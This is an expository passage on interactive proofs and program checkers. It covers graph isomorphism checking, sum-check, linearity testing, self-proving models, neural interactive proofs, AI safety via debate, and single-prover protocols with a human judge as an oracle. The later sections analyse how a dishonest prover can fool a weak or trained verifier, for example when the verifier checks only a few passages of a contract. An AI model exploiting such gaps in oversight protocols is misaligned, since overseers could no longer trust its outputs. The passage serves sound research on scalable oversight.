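Hirsch and Volkovich do not know whether the tester is necessary. Without it, the random sampling might still produce bad advice, and they have no other way to avoid wrong answers. They also leave open whether every language in OM has a version with exactly one acceptable advice string, as it does if NP has small circuits. Nobody has shown that any of the three larger classes contains another, though they may turn out to be comparable. It is also unknown whether OM contains, for each k, a language that circuits of size n^k cannot decide. OMIN does, and it is the smallest class known to have both this property and a Karp–Lipton collapse.

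## Program checkers: testing one answer by questioning the same program

The search for a satisfying assignment checks a circuit's "yes" by running the same circuit on smaller formulas. In 1989 Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan turned this idea into a general method. Suppose a program P for some task has produced an answer on an input x. The checker has no information about P's code, but it can run P on other inputs. No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it is right on all inputs, so Blum and Kannan aimed to check only the answer claim, that P is right on x.

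Arora and Barak (2007), in *Computational Complexity*, define a *checker* for a task as a randomised polynomial-time algorithm C that receives x, may run P as a subroutine, and meets two conditions:

- If P is correct on every input, C accepts with probability at least 2/3.
- If P is wrong on x, C accepts with probability less than 1/3.

Repetition reduces both error probabilities, as it does for interactive proofs. The designer writes C once for the task, and C must work for every P, including one built to fool it. If P is right on x but wrong elsewhere, C may either accept or reject, so a rejection is good evidence of a fault somewhere in P, but acceptance supports only the answer on x. The definition also assumes that P is a fixed function, so its answer to a question cannot depend on earlier questions. A program that remembers earlier queries violates this assumption, but restarting it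 before each query fixes this.

If a polynomial-time algorithm solves the task, C can ignore P and compute the answer itself. Checkers therefore matter mainly for harder tasks, although Blum and Kannan also found some that save work on easy ones. The hardest polynomial-time problems, which theorists believe do not parallelise well, have checkers that run very fast on parallel machines.

### The graph isomorphism checker

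Two graphs are *isomorphic* if renumbering the vertices of one turns it into the other. No known polynomial-time algorithm decides whether two graphs are isomorphic. Suppose P receives two graphs G and H, each with n vertices.

If P answers "isomorphic", the checker uses P to find the renumbering. It attaches a distinctive marker, such as a large cluster of new vertices, to the first vertex of G and the same marker to a vertex of H, then runs P on the marked graphs. If P is correct, it answers "isomorphic" for at least one of the n vertices of H. The checker keeps that pair, marks the second vertex of G with a different marker, and continues. After at most about n^2 queries it has a complete renumbering and can compare the edges directly, so it never accepts a wrong "isomorphic" answer.

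If P answers "not isomorphic", the checker flips a coin to choose G or H, renumbers the chosen graph at random to get a new graph K, and asks P whether G and K are isomorphic. P passes if it answers "yes" when K came from G, or "no" when K came from H. A correct P always passes when G and H are not isomorphic.

But if G and H are isomorphic, a random renumbering of G has the same distribution as a random renumbering of H. K then carries no information about the coin, so P's answer matches the coin with probability 1/2. After k rounds with fresh coins, a wrong "not isomorphic" passes with probability at most 2^(−k), which is less than one in a million for k = 20.

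For example, let G be a path of four vertices, let H be a star with one centre and three leaves, and let P be a program that always outputs "not isomorphic". Its answer on G and H is correct. The checker still rejects P the first time the coin selects G, because P then outputs "not isomorphic" for G and a renumbered copy of G. The definition allows this rejection because P is faulty.

### Which problems have checkers

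The coin-flipping test is an interactive proof that two graphs are not isomorphic, with P as the prover. P can fill this role only because the honest prover never has to do anything harder than decide isomorphism. Blum and Kannan showed more generally that a language L has a checker if and only if both L and its complement have interactive proofs in which the honest prover answers only questions about membership in L. The prover, honest or not, must be a fixed function, as in the definition of a checker.

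A checker built from such proofs first runs P on x. If P answers "yes", the checker runs the proof that x is in L, using P as the prover, and if P answers "no", it runs the proof that x is not in L, again with P as the prover. A correct P acts as the honest prover, so the checker accepts. If P is wrong on x, the claim being proved is false, and by soundness the checker rejects with high probability for any prover, including P.

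For the other direction, suppose L has a checker and a prover wants to show that x is in L. The verifier first asks the prover whether x is in L and rejects unless the answer is "yes". It then runs the checker, sending the checker's queries to the prover. If x is not in L, the prover has acted as a program that is wrong on x, so the checker probably rejects. The proof for the complement is the same, with "no" in place of "yes".

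PSPACE-complete problems, to which every problem in PSPACE translates, have checkers because the interactive proofs for PSPACE need a prover with only the power of PSPACE. Exponential time, EXP, is the class of problems solvable in at most 2^(n^c) steps for some constant c. Babai, Fortnow and Lund proved in *Non-Deterministic Exponential Time Has Two-Prover Interactive Protocols* that EXP-complete problems have checkers too. Ordinary interactive proofs cannot handle these problems unless PSPACE equals EXP. Checkers can because their prover must be a fixed function, whereas an ordinary prover can adapt a lie to earlier questions. A verifier with two provers who cannot communicate can detect such adaptation by asking the first prover all its questions and then asking the second a randomly chosen one of them. If the first prover adapted its answers, the two will sometimes disagree, and repeating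 the procedure makes a disagreement very likely.

No one knows whether SAT has a checker. Self-reduction can verify a "yes" from a program for SAT, so the difficulty is in verifying a "no". The known interactive proof that a formula is unsatisfiable requires the prover to count satisfying assignments. Counting them seems much harder than deciding whether one exists, since an algorithm with a counting oracle can solve every problem in the polynomial hierarchy in polynomial time. A program for SAT may therefore be correct but too weak to act as the prover. A checker for SAT would need a new interactive proof of unsatisfiability in which the prover only answers questions about satisfiability.

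### The sum-check protocol on a small formula

The proof by counting uses the sum-check protocol of Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan, in which the verifier evaluates only a single term of the sum, at a random point. Take the formula

(x or y) and (not y or z).

It has four satisfying assignments. If y is false, x must be true and z is free, and if y is true, z must be true and x is free. To turn the formula into a polynomial, replace "not y" by 1 − y, "x or y" by x + y − xy, and "and" by multiplication. This gives

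g(x, y, z) = (x + y − xy)(1 − y + yz).

On 0/1 inputs, g is 1 if the formula is true and 0 otherwise, so the number of satisfying assignments is the sum of g over all eight inputs. All arithmetic is modulo 101, which preserves the count because it cannot exceed 8. The variable y occurs squared in g, so g is not the low-degree extension of the formula, but the verifier can compute g at any point directly from the formula.

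The prover claims that the sum is 4. In the first round, it leaves x as a variable, adds up g over the four choices of y and z, and sends the resulting polynomial, 2x + 1. The verifier checks that the values at x = 0 and x = 1 add up to 4. It then picks a random number, say 10, and substitutes it for x. The prover now has to show that the sum of g(10, y, z) over y and z is 2·10 + 1 = 21. They repeat this process for y and z in the next two rounds.

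| Round | Polynomial sent | Values at 0 and 1 | Random number | Next value to prove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2x + 1 | 1 + 3 = 4 | x = 10 | 21 |
| 2 | 9y² − 28y + 20 | 20 + 1 = 21 | y = 3 | 17 |
| 3 | 34 − 51z | 34 − 17 = 17 | z = 5 | −221, which is 82 modulo 101 |

No sum remains after the third round, so the verifier computes g(10, 3, 5) = (−17)·13 = −221 from the formula itself, finds that it matches, and accepts.

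Suppose the prover asserts that the count is 5. It cannot send the true polynomial, 2x + 1, because the values at 0 and 1 add up to 4. It might send x + 2, whose values are 2 and 3. The two polynomials agree only at x = 1, so with probability 100/101 the verifier picks a number at which they differ. If the verifier picks 10, the prover must defend the false claim that the remaining sum is 12, when it is really 21. It then has to send another false polynomial, in y.

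Two different polynomials of degree d in one variable agree at no more than d points. The degree of g is 1 in x, 2 in y and 1 in z, so a cheating prover goes undetected with probability at most (1 + 2 + 1)/101, or about 4 per cent. Otherwise, the prover ends with a false value for g at the chosen point, and the verifier detects this by calculating the value itself.

Babai and colleagues bound the probability of error by md/|F|, where m is the number of variables, d is the maximum degree in each variable, and |F| is the size of the field. For a formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses, d is at most 400. If the field has more than 2^100 elements, the probability of error is below 10^(−25). The verifier needs only 100 rounds to check a sum with 2^100 terms. If it confirms that the sum is zero, it has verified that the formula is unsatisfiable.

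The proof for PSPACE applies the same idea to formulas with alternating "there exists" and "for all" quantifiers. Deciding whether such a formula is true is PSPACE-complete. "For all y" becomes the product of the values at y = 0 and y = 1, and each product can double the degree in the remaining variables, so after k products the prover might have to send 2^k coefficients. Arora and Barak describe a remedy. Because 0 and 1 equal all their own powers, replacing x^5 by x, for example, changes nothing on 0/1 inputs. The protocol adds rounds in which the verifier checks such replacements, which keep the degree of every message at 2 or less.

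A machine with polynomial memory can compute each bit of the honest prover's messages, so each bit is the answer to a PSPACE question and can be found by deciding another quantified formula. A program that decides quantified formulas can therefore supply every message needed to check its own answers.

### A circuit in place of the prover

These proofs give a collapse theorem in the style of Karp and Lipton. If PSPACE is in P/poly, then PSPACE equals MA, the class in which Merlin sends one message and Arthur checks it with random coins.

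Let L be a language in PSPACE. The honest prover's replies are computable in PSPACE, so under the assumption a polynomial-size circuit computes them. Merlin sends this circuit to Arthur, who runs the interactive proof using the circuit as the prover. If x is in L, the correct circuit makes Arthur accept. If x is not in L, no prover can convince him with more than a small probability, and this includes any circuit Merlin sends, because Merlin must fix it before Arthur flips his coins. So PSPACE is contained in MA, and the reverse inclusion holds because MA is contained in IP.

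Babai and colleagues similarly proved that if EXP is in P/poly, then EXP equals MA. Merlin's circuit can replace a prover that must be a fixed function, because a circuit has no memory of earlier questions. Albert Meyer had already shown that the same assumption puts EXP in the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, which contains MA.

The honest circuit depends only on the length of x, so it is advice in the strict sense. (It has to handle questions to the prover that may be longer than x, but their length is at most polynomial in the length of x.) The interactive proof lets Arthur check this untrusted advice on each input as he uses it. PSPACE is closed under complement, so he can verify "no" answers in the same way.

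Arthur would therefore be better off with a stranger's circuit for a PSPACE-complete problem than with one for SAT, even though the PSPACE circuit is supposed to do far more. He could also use it to decide satisfiability, with a proof of either answer. His check needs only the circuit, not the enormously powerful prover in Goldreich and Meir's dialogue, but he has to repeat it for every new x.

Babai called MA the class of "publishable proofs" because the reader of such a proof does not have to question its author. Babai, Fortnow and colleagues showed in *BPP Has Subexponential Time Simulations Unless EXPTIME Has Publishable Proofs* that if some problems in EXP lack such proofs, meaning that EXP does not equal MA, then deterministic algorithms can solve every problem in BPP in subexponential time, at least for infinitely many input lengths. This would limit how much randomness can help an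 algorithm.

A checker can also help find a good program. For an EXP-complete language, an algorithm can try many short programs, run the checker on each one's answer, and output the first answer that passes. Boaz Barak used such checkers in 2002 to show that randomised machines with a little advice can solve more problems when given more time. For every constant c, some language is solvable by these machines in polynomial time with on the order of log log n advice bits, but not in time n^c with the same amount. Nobody has proved this for BPP without advice.

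### Functions that no checker can check

A checker has to learn something about the answer on x from P's answers on other inputs. Andrew Yao's 1990 paper *Coherent functions and program checkers* named the property that makes this possible *coherence*. A function is coherent if its value at one point can be worked out from its values elsewhere. For a set A, this means that a randomised polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether x is in A by asking an oracle about membership in A for any strings except x.

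Every checkable set is coherent, meaning that an oracle for the set can be used to decide whether a string x belongs to it without asking the oracle about x. The procedure runs the checker on x with each of two simulated programs. Both programs answer as the oracle does on every other string, but on x one answers "yes" and the other "no". With high probability, the checker accepts the program that is correct everywhere and rejects the one that is wrong on x, which reveals the right answer. An *incoherent* set therefore has no checker.

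Polynomial advice does not always make a checker possible. Richard Beigel and Joan Feigenbaum (1992) called a set *strongly incoherent* if even polynomial-size circuits cannot decide whether x is in the set by asking about other strings. Such a set has no checker with polynomial advice, because Adleman's argument would fix the checker's random bits and turn it into a circuit that does this. Beigel and Feigenbaum proved that some set decidable in space s(n) is strongly incoherent whenever s(n) grows faster than every polynomial and can be computed within that space. In *Languages that are easier than their proofs*, Beigel, Bellare and colleagues (1991) had already constructed incoherent sets in space n^(log n).

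A counting argument shows why such sets exist. Suppose every string of length n gets an independent random bit, and a circuit with t gates tries to compute the bit of x from the others. It can query at most t other strings, whose bits are independent of the bit of x, so it succeeds with probability 1/2. The same is true if we then test the circuit on another string whose bit is still unknown, and so on. Each test reveals at most t + 1 bits, so there are at least 2^n/(t+1) tests, and the circuit passes them all with probability at most 2^(−2^n/(t+1)). There are at most about 2^(t²) circuits of this size, so for moderate t, nearly every table of bits makes every such circuit fail on some string.

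A machine does not need the full table of 2^n random bits. About t^3 bits are enough to outnumber the circuits in the same way, with all other strings left out of the set. The machine can search for the first table that works and reuse its memory for each attempt, so the search needs space only polynomial in t. If t grows slightly faster than every polynomial, so does the space. (Leaving all but a few widely spaced lengths empty prevents circuits from getting help from longer strings.)

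Proving these results for PSPACE or NP without an assumption would be a major breakthrough. Every set in P has a trivial checker, so an uncheckable set in PSPACE would prove that PSPACE differs from P. The known results for NP are therefore conditional. Beigel and Feigenbaum showed that NP contains an incoherent set if nondeterministic machines can solve some problem in triple-exponential time that randomised machines cannot. Bellare and Goldwasser (1994), in *The Complexity of Decision versus Search*, obtained uncheckable languages in NP from similar assumptions. Their main result, which assumes that deterministic and nondeterministic double-exponential time differ, gives a language in NP for which a program that decides membership does not help to find proofs of membership.

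Beigel and Feigenbaum proved that every NP-complete set is coherent, so incoherence cannot settle whether SAT has a checker. For SAT, coherence follows from self-reducibility. Coherence is necessary for a checker but may not be sufficient, because the oracle in its definition answers correctly on every string except x, whereas a checker must handle a program that may be wrong on any input.

### Testing and correcting linear functions

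Some specifications relate the answers on different inputs by a simple equation, which takes little computation to check. Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld studied linear functions. A function f that maps n bits to one bit is *linear* if f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y) for all x and y, where bits are added modulo 2, so that 1 + 1 = 0. Such a function adds up a fixed selection of the input's bits, for example the first and the third.

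The test for whether P is close to linear picks x and y at random and checks whether P(x) + P(y) = P(x + y), which takes three queries. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare explain that two queries would not be enough, because a function can be far from linear and still match some linear function at any two points. The lecture notes *Linearity Testing* prove that the share of inputs on which P differs from the nearest linear function is at most 9/2 times the probability that P fails one run of the test. Fourier analysis removes the factor of 9/2. So 500 runs, which take 1,500 queries, will almost certainly expose a P that differs from every linear function on at least 1 per cent of inputs, whether n is 100 or a million.

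If P agrees with a linear function f on most inputs, the checker can also correct the remaining errors. To find f(x), it picks a random r and computes P(x + r) + P(r). If P is right on both queries, the result is f(x), because r cancels. Each query on its own is uniformly random, so if P errs on 1 per cent of all inputs, the result is wrong with probability at most 2 per cent. The majority of three attempts is wrong with probability at most about 0.12 per cent. These bounds hold for every x, including those on which P always errs. Warmbrand (2003), in *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs*, expresses such guarantees through a parameter β, and both the tester and the corrector can be right with probability 1 − β for any chosen β.

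A program that always outputs 0 passes the linearity test, so the test alone does not identify the right function. Suppose P is supposed to multiply numbers by a constant b modulo M. The same kind of test, with addition modulo M, shows that P nearly always multiplies by some constant. To find that constant, the checker computes P(1 + r) − P(r) for several random r and compares the most common result with b. It uses only additions and subtractions, which take less computation than the multiplication it is checking. Image classifiers satisfy weaker relations. A slightly brighter copy of a photograph should get the same label, but a network that labels every photograph "cat" also passes that test, and there is no counterpart to the value at 1 that would expose it.

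Babai and colleagues extended self-correction to much harder functions by using low-degree extensions. Let g be the low-degree extension of a function on n bits, over a field with more than n + 1 elements. To find g(x), the corrector picks a random direction r and asks the program for the values at x + r, x + 2r, ..., x + (n+1)r. Along the line through these points, g is a polynomial in one variable of degree at most n, so n + 1 correct values determine it, including its value at x. Each query is again uniformly random. For n = 100, if the program errs on one point in 10,000, an attempt fails with a probability of about 1 per cent. Functions of this kind are called *random-self-reducible*. *On coherence, random-self-reducibility, and self-correction* defines the property for sets. A set has it if random queries, whose distribution depends only on the length of x, are enough to decide whether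 x is in the set.

For an EXP-complete language, the tester draws n^3 random points and verifies the program's value at each one with an interactive proof in which the program acts as the provers. A program that passes is almost certainly right on all but a 1/n^2 fraction of points, and the corrector then gives the right answer on every input with high probability. PSPACE-complete languages also have testers and correctors of this kind.

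## Models trained to prove their answers, and human judgement as the standard

A program checker has to get its evidence from a program that only answers the original question, and a correct program for SAT may be too weak to supply that evidence. A trained model can avoid this restriction because it can learn to produce the prover's messages as well as the answers. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues call such models *self-proving* in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024).

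### A trained prover and a fixed verifier

The definition starts from a function F that gives the right answers, a distribution of inputs, and a verifier V designed for F. The model receives an input x and outputs an answer y. V then queries the model and accepts or rejects y. For every input and every prover, V accepts a wrong answer with probability at most s, the *soundness error*. V is therefore the verifier of an ordinary interactive proof, and such a verifier exists in principle for every problem in PSPACE.

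The model's *verifiability* is the probability that V accepts when x comes from the distribution and the model supplies both the answer and the proof. If this is at least β, the model is β-self-proving, and its answers are right with probability at least β − s, because V accepts a wrong answer with probability at most s. Verifiability is an average over the distribution, whereas soundness holds for every input, so a model with 95 per cent verifiability might fail on every question of some rare kind. A user who asks such a question will probably get a rejection, and the probability that V accepts a wrong answer is still at most s.

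Amit and colleagues tested the idea on finding the greatest common divisor of two integers, where one message is enough to prove an answer. For 252 and 198, the model answers 18 and sends the coefficients 4 and −5. V checks that 18 divides both numbers and that 4·252 − 5·198 = 18. Any common divisor of 252 and 198 also divides 4·252 − 5·198, so none can be larger than 18. The wrong answer 6 also divides both numbers, but it fails the second check because every integer combination of 252 and 198 is a multiple of 18. No wrong answer can pass both checks, so s is zero. Euclid's algorithm finds the divisor quickly without a model, so the proofs aren't needed in practice and the task tests only whether a model can learn to produce them.

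If V rejects an answer, Amit and colleagues suggest generating a new one or finding a better model. Retrying is safe only if s is very small. With s = 1 per cent, a model that always gets some question wrong has up to a 63 per cent chance of having a wrong answer accepted within 100 attempts. Repeating V's check on each answer makes s small enough.

### Two ways to train the prover

A *transcript* consists of the answer, V's questions and the prover's replies. In *transcript learning*, the model trains on transcripts that V has accepted. If the model gives the tokens in the answer and replies probabilities α_1, ..., α_k, it reproduces them all with probability α_1·...·α_k. By the product rule, the gradient of this product is the product times the sum of the gradients of log α_i. Each training step moves the weights along this gradient, which on average increases the chance that the model's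 transcript matches an accepted one exactly. This chance is a lower bound on verifiability, because V may also accept other proofs. The steps can be tiny when proofs are long, because the product shrinks as tokens are added. A model that gives each of 500 tokens a probability of 0.99 reproduces the whole sequence less than 1 per cent of the time.

The trainer needs a supply of accepted transcripts. If the honest prover runs in polynomial time, the trainer can run it. If proofs are hard to find, the trainer may be able to start from the proof and work back to the question. Amit and colleagues give the example of a prime p that comes with the prime factors of p − 1. Finding these factors is generally hard when p is large, but one can multiply known primes (including 2), add 1 and test whether the result is prime, which usually takes only a few attempts. However, inputs made this way must follow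 the same distribution as those the model will receive in use.

*Reinforcement learning from verifier feedback* needs no transcripts. The model generates its own answers and replies while the training program runs V. The weights change only when V accepts, to make the accepted transcript more likely. On average, these updates follow the gradient of verifiability, so the model can learn from any proof that V accepts. If V never accepts, the model learns nothing, so Amit and colleagues propose starting with transcript learning.

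Transcript learning also provably reaches an expected verifiability of at least 1 − ε with a number of samples that grows as C²/ε², where C is the number of tokens the prover sends. The proof assumes that some setting of the weights already achieves 1 − ε/2, and that the chance of matching a transcript is a concave function of the weights, so that following the gradient cannot end at a local maximum that falls short of the global one. Neural networks generally lack this concavity, so the theorem is more useful for understanding how the number of samples grows with the length of the proof than for guaranteeing that training will work.

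Bad transcripts or a failed training run can lower verifiability, but they don't affect soundness, because V would reject wrong answers just as reliably. The user has to trust V's code and the proof of its soundness, but not the model or its trainer.

Amit and colleagues regard reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a widely used way to train language models, as an implementation of their second method. But the two can differ in what they give the user. If the rewards come from comparing answers with stored solutions, the model may become more accurate, but a user with a new question has no stored solution to check the answer against and gets no proof.

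### When the verifier learns too

For many tasks, nobody can write down a verifier like V. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) gives the example of deciding whether a program matches an English description of what it should do. The paper's verifier is a second neural network, weaker than the prover. It learns from labelled examples which queries to send and when to accept.

Hammond and Adam-Day treat training as a game. In their protocol nip, a prover and a verifier take turns sending messages. The verifier is trained to minimise the sum of its worst-case error rates on valid and invalid inputs, and the prover is trained to make the verifier accept every input. They prove that a pair of strategies is a valid interactive proof exactly when it is an approximate *Stackelberg equilibrium*, in which the verifier commits to a strategy first and the prover then responds as well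 as it can. This order matches the definition of soundness, where the verifier is fixed and any prover may try to make it accept an invalid input.

They compare nip with several other protocols:

| Protocol | Provers | Communication | Power in theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| adp | 1 | The prover sends one message | NP |
| mac | 2, competing | A single exchange | MA |
| debate | 2, competing | Several rounds | PSPACE |
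| nip | 1 | Several rounds | PSPACE |
| mnip | 2, cooperating | Several rounds, with no contact between the provers | NEXP |

The last column describes ideal players. Real training minimises the average error on a finite sample instead of the worst error over all inputs, and it may converge to strategies that are not an equilibrium. Even when a valid proof system exists, an equilibrium of the adp game may not be one.

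The first experiment used graph isomorphism, with 10,000 random graphs of about ten vertices each. Hammond and Adam-Day limited the verifier's number of layers so that it could not solve the task alone. Under nip, verifiers learned to classify valid instances almost perfectly, while the other protocols brought no improvement. Hammond and Adam-Day attribute this to a simple strategy that suits nip, in which the verifier picks a random vertex in one graph and asks the prover for a similar vertex in the other. Under adp the verifier cannot ask anything, and with two provers the strategy is harder to learn. The strategy lacks the guarantee of Blum and Kannan's coin-flipping test, since two graphs can have similar vertices without being isomorphic.

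The second experiment used programming problems with human-written Python solutions. For each problem, GPT-4o-mini inserted a subtle bug into one of two solutions, and the researchers confirmed that the altered solution failed at least one test case. The median change was seven characters. GPT-4o acted as prover and GPT-4o-mini as verifier, and both were fine-tuned for eight rounds on their own interactions. All protocols were somewhat more accurate than a verifier trained alone, and nip and mnip gained the most, at around 11 per cent.

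Part of this advantage came from the way the lone verifier was trained. It started out accepting too few programs, and training made this worse because the fine-tuning data included only interactions in which the verifier guessed correctly. When Hammond and Adam-Day replaced some of its guesses with the true labels, the lone verifier became much more accurate, while the average accuracy of the other protocols changed little.

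To estimate worst-case performance, they ran each test input ten times and counted the inputs on which the verifier was wrong every time. Most protocols did much better on this measure than the verifier alone, and mnip did best. The corrected training improved every protocol, especially debate. The measure is lenient, though, because an input on which the verifier errs nine times in ten has only a 35 per cent chance of being counted.

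For Amit and colleagues' verifier, one can prove a bound on the soundness error before training begins, and the bound holds for all provers. A trained verifier has only been shown to resist the particular provers it was run against, on the inputs in the test set, and a stronger prover may find questions on which the verifier fails. Hammond and Adam-Day warn that their methods lack the strength of the theorems behind them and should not count as a guarantee of safety.

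### Human judgement as an oracle

Some specifications exist only in people's judgement. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) considers a language model that drafts contracts. Every passage has to be right, since a misplaced comma can cost millions, and only a person can say what a passage means. But having experts read every draft in full would be far too expensive. The paper models the expert as an oracle O, which a computation can query on any string but cannot look inside. The computation can make many queries and combine the answers by explicit rules.

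A theorem about proofs *relativises* if it stays true whenever the prover and the verifier are both given the same oracle, whatever that oracle is. The theorem IP = PSPACE does not relativise. The alignment team of the UK's AI Security Institute argues that, for specifications that depend on human judgement, results about interactive proofs matter for AI safety only if they relativise. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) takes this claim as its starting point. The argument does not apply to computing a greatest common divisor, because whether the answer is correct does not depend on human judgement.

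The difficulty appears in the last step of the sum-check protocol, when the verifier evaluates a polynomial at a random point of a finite field. Suppose the formula contains a judgement O(y, z), where the bits y and z select one of four passages. At the point y = 3, z = 5, no passage exists for anyone to judge. The low-degree extension of O does have a value there, which is

8·O(0,0) − 10·O(0,1) − 12·O(1,0) + 15·O(1,1),

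but the verifier needs all four judgements to compute it. If O judges strings of 100 bits, it needs 2^100. The prover could supply the value instead, but the verifier would have no way to check it.

A better encoding cannot solve the problem in general either. Suppose a contract has 1,000 passages, the judge approves of all of them, and an honest prover convinces the verifier of this with probability at least 2/3. If the verifier asks the judge about q passages, at least one particular passage has a probability of at most q/1,000 of being checked. Now replace the judge with one who rejects that passage and approves of all the others. A dishonest prover can behave exactly as the honest one did, and the verifier can detect the change only if it asks about that passage. It therefore accepts the now-false claim with probability at least 2/3 − q/1,000. Reducing this to 1/3 requires asking about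 at least 334 passages. Cryptography does not help, because the dishonest prover needs no more computing power than the honest one. Chen and colleagues cite a general theorem of this kind by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan.

The same argument applies to the claim that the judge approves of all 2^n strings of length n. A machine with polynomial memory can check them one by one, but a polynomial-time verifier can ask about only a tiny fraction of them. So, relative to a suitable oracle, PSPACE contains problems that have no interactive proof with a single prover.

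### Two competing provers

A second prover that tries to refute the first makes the contract easy to check. If the contract has a bad passage, the second prover identifies it, and the verifier asks the judge about that passage alone. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this kind of contest in 2018 and called it *debate*. They showed that with perfect players and a polynomial-time verifier, debate decides exactly the problems in PSPACE, and this result relativises.

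The proof translates every question in PSPACE into a statement of the form "there is an x_1 such that for all y_1 there is an x_2 ...", followed by a condition that a polynomial-time algorithm can test, if necessary by asking O. One prover chooses the x's and argues that the statement is true. The other chooses the y's and argues that it is false. After all the choices are made, the verifier tests the condition once, with the judge's help. If the statement is true, the first prover always has a choice that keeps it true, and so wins. Otherwise, the second prover wins in the same way. All the choices are ordinary bits, so the judge never has to answer a question about a field point. Conversely, a machine with polynomial memory can work out who wins by going through all possible debates.

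But perfect play may take exponential time, so an honest prover with limited computing power might lose to a lie it cannot refute quickly enough. In *doubly-efficient debate*, the honest prover needs only polynomial time to win, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. For a computation with T steps and memory S, Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a protocol in which the honest prover takes on the order of T·log T steps, the verifier takes on the order of S·log T steps, and the number of questions to the judge is constant.

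Repeated halving shows how such bounds are possible. One prover states what the memory contained halfway through the computation, and the other says which half contains an error. They then repeat the process on that half. About 20 rounds reduce a million-step computation to a single step, which takes at most one judgement to check. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also extend their results to judges whose answers vary at random.

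The method requires models to write out their reasoning so that a careful person could, with enough time, judge all of it. During training, the provers predict what the judge would say, and real people answer only the verifier's questions. In use, nobody consults a human judge, and the user relies on the first model's answer unless the second model points out a flaw. The user must trust that the trained second model can find flaws and will point them out.

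Debate assumes that the two models are equally capable and that one of them has reason to be truthful, which depends on lies being harder to construct than to refute. Chen and colleagues doubt that these conditions will hold. Experiments with language models give debate limited support. According to Hammond and Adam-Day, Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that debate worked better than a single adviser but improved little on the judge working alone. That year, Arnesen and colleagues found that training the provers made judges more accurate in debate, but not with a single adviser.

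### One prover and a computation that tolerates errors

The argument with the 1,000 passages depends on a verdict that a single judgement can overturn. Chen and colleagues show that one prover is enough if this cannot happen. They call a computation *ε-robust* if its output stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the judge's answers change. For example, if a proposal passes by majority vote and 700 of 1,000 judges approve it, up to 199 of their answers can change without affecting the result.

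Their simplest protocol handles computations in which no question depends on the answer to another. The prover records every question and answer. Given this record, the rest of the computation contains no oracle, so the methods that failed on the oracle can work on the record. The prover and verifier then run an *interactive proof of proximity*, in which the verifier reads only a few entries of a long string and rejects strings that are far from every valid one. The prover learns only at the end which entries the verifier needs. The verifier then puts the questions in those entries to the judge and compares the judge's answers with the recorded ones. Another interactive proof, which involves no oracle, shows that these questions are the ones the computation generates.

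Suppose the prover claims that the output is 1 when it is really 0. The true record gives 0, and by robustness so does every record that differs from it in at most a fraction ε of its entries. The true record is therefore far from any record that would support the claim. The verifier's checks force the prover to reveal true entries, so the proof of proximity very probably fails.

If later questions depend on earlier answers, each level of questions needs its own proof of proximity. Many records lie close to the true one, so the prover could cheat by switching between them from one proof to the next. Chen and colleagues prevent this by having the prover send a checksum of each level at the start. Among all the records close to a given one, at most one fits the checksum.

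A third protocol uses cryptography. The prover condenses the record into a short *hash*, which fixes the record's contents, then proves that it knows a record with this hash that leads to the claimed output. The verifier asks for random entries and checks them with the judge. If more than a fraction ε of the entries are wrong, these checks will very probably find an error. By robustness, fewer errors cannot change the output. This protocol is sound only against provers with limited computing power, who cannot find two records with the same hash.

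The table below gives the approximate resources required, leaving out logarithmic factors and factors that depend on the desired confidence and the length of a question. The computation has an input of length n, circuit depth D, and ℓ questions arranged in d levels.

| Setting | Questions to the oracle | Verifier's time | Rounds | Sound against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, questions fixed in advance | 1/ε | εℓD + 1/ε + n | D | All provers |
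| Robust, questions depend on answers | d/ε | d(εℓD + 1/ε + n) | dD | All provers |
| Robust, with cryptography | 1/ε | 1/ε + n | Constant | Polynomial-time provers |
| Low-degree oracle, with cryptography | 1 | n | About constant | Polynomial-time provers |

The honest prover in the first two protocols needs time polynomial in the size of the computation. The verifier needs a person only to answer its questions. With ε = 1 per cent, it asks hundreds or low thousands of them, even if the full computation would require a million.

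Real judgements may not satisfy the assumption. Chen and colleagues argue that because people make mistakes, a result that depends on a few judgements would mean little. But they also use the example of a contract in which every passage must be correct. That rule is not robust, because if exactly one passage is bad, changing one answer reverses the verdict. Their protocols can still expose a contract in which more than a fraction ε of the passages are bad, but so can a verifier who checks random passages without a prover. A prover is useful for more complicated computations, whose results a few random judgements would not reveal.

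Chen and colleagues suggest making tasks robust by rephrasing questions or asking several people and taking the majority answer. This reduces accidental errors, but it does not reduce the number of judgements needed to verify a fragile computation. Suppose the result depends on each of k questions, and r people answer each one. Changing about r/2 of the kr answers is enough to reverse one majority, so ε has to be below about 1/(2k). The verifier then needs on the order of 2k judgements, more than if it had asked each question once. The task itself has to be robust, with many separate judgements supporting the same conclusion. Robustness is even harder to achieve when one answer determines the later questions. For example, if an early judgement determines which country's law applies to a contract, changing that judgement alone may change everything that follows.

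The protocol for low-degree oracles requires no robustness. The prover commits to two polynomials, one encoding the questions and the other the answers. The verifier compares them with the oracle at a single random field point, and if any answer is false, the comparison almost certainly fails. This works only if the oracle is a low-degree polynomial that can answer at field points, which a human judge cannot do. A database such as the web has a low-degree extension, but computing its value at a random point generally means reading the entire database, so someone the verifier trusts would have to do this. Chen and colleagues present the result as a first step towards oracles that simple machine-learning models can imitate.

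### Advice in place of the judge

A record of the judge's opinions would count as advice, since the same record could serve every input and every model. But the record would be far too long if the opinions were arbitrary, because most yes/no functions on n bits have no short description. Even a record that may be wrong on 1 per cent of the strings would need about 92 per cent of the 2^n bits in a full table.

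A short record of the judgements is possible if a small circuit can compute them. The verifier can then take that circuit as advice and no longer needs the judge. Because the circuit consists of ordinary gates, it also has an arithmetic encoding, which removes the obstacle to single-prover proofs. For computations without oracles, *Towards a Doubly Efficient IP=PSPACE* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives such proofs for every language that a machine can decide with polynomial memory in time T = n^(O(log n)). The prover runs in time polynomial in T, and the verifier runs in time polynomial in n.

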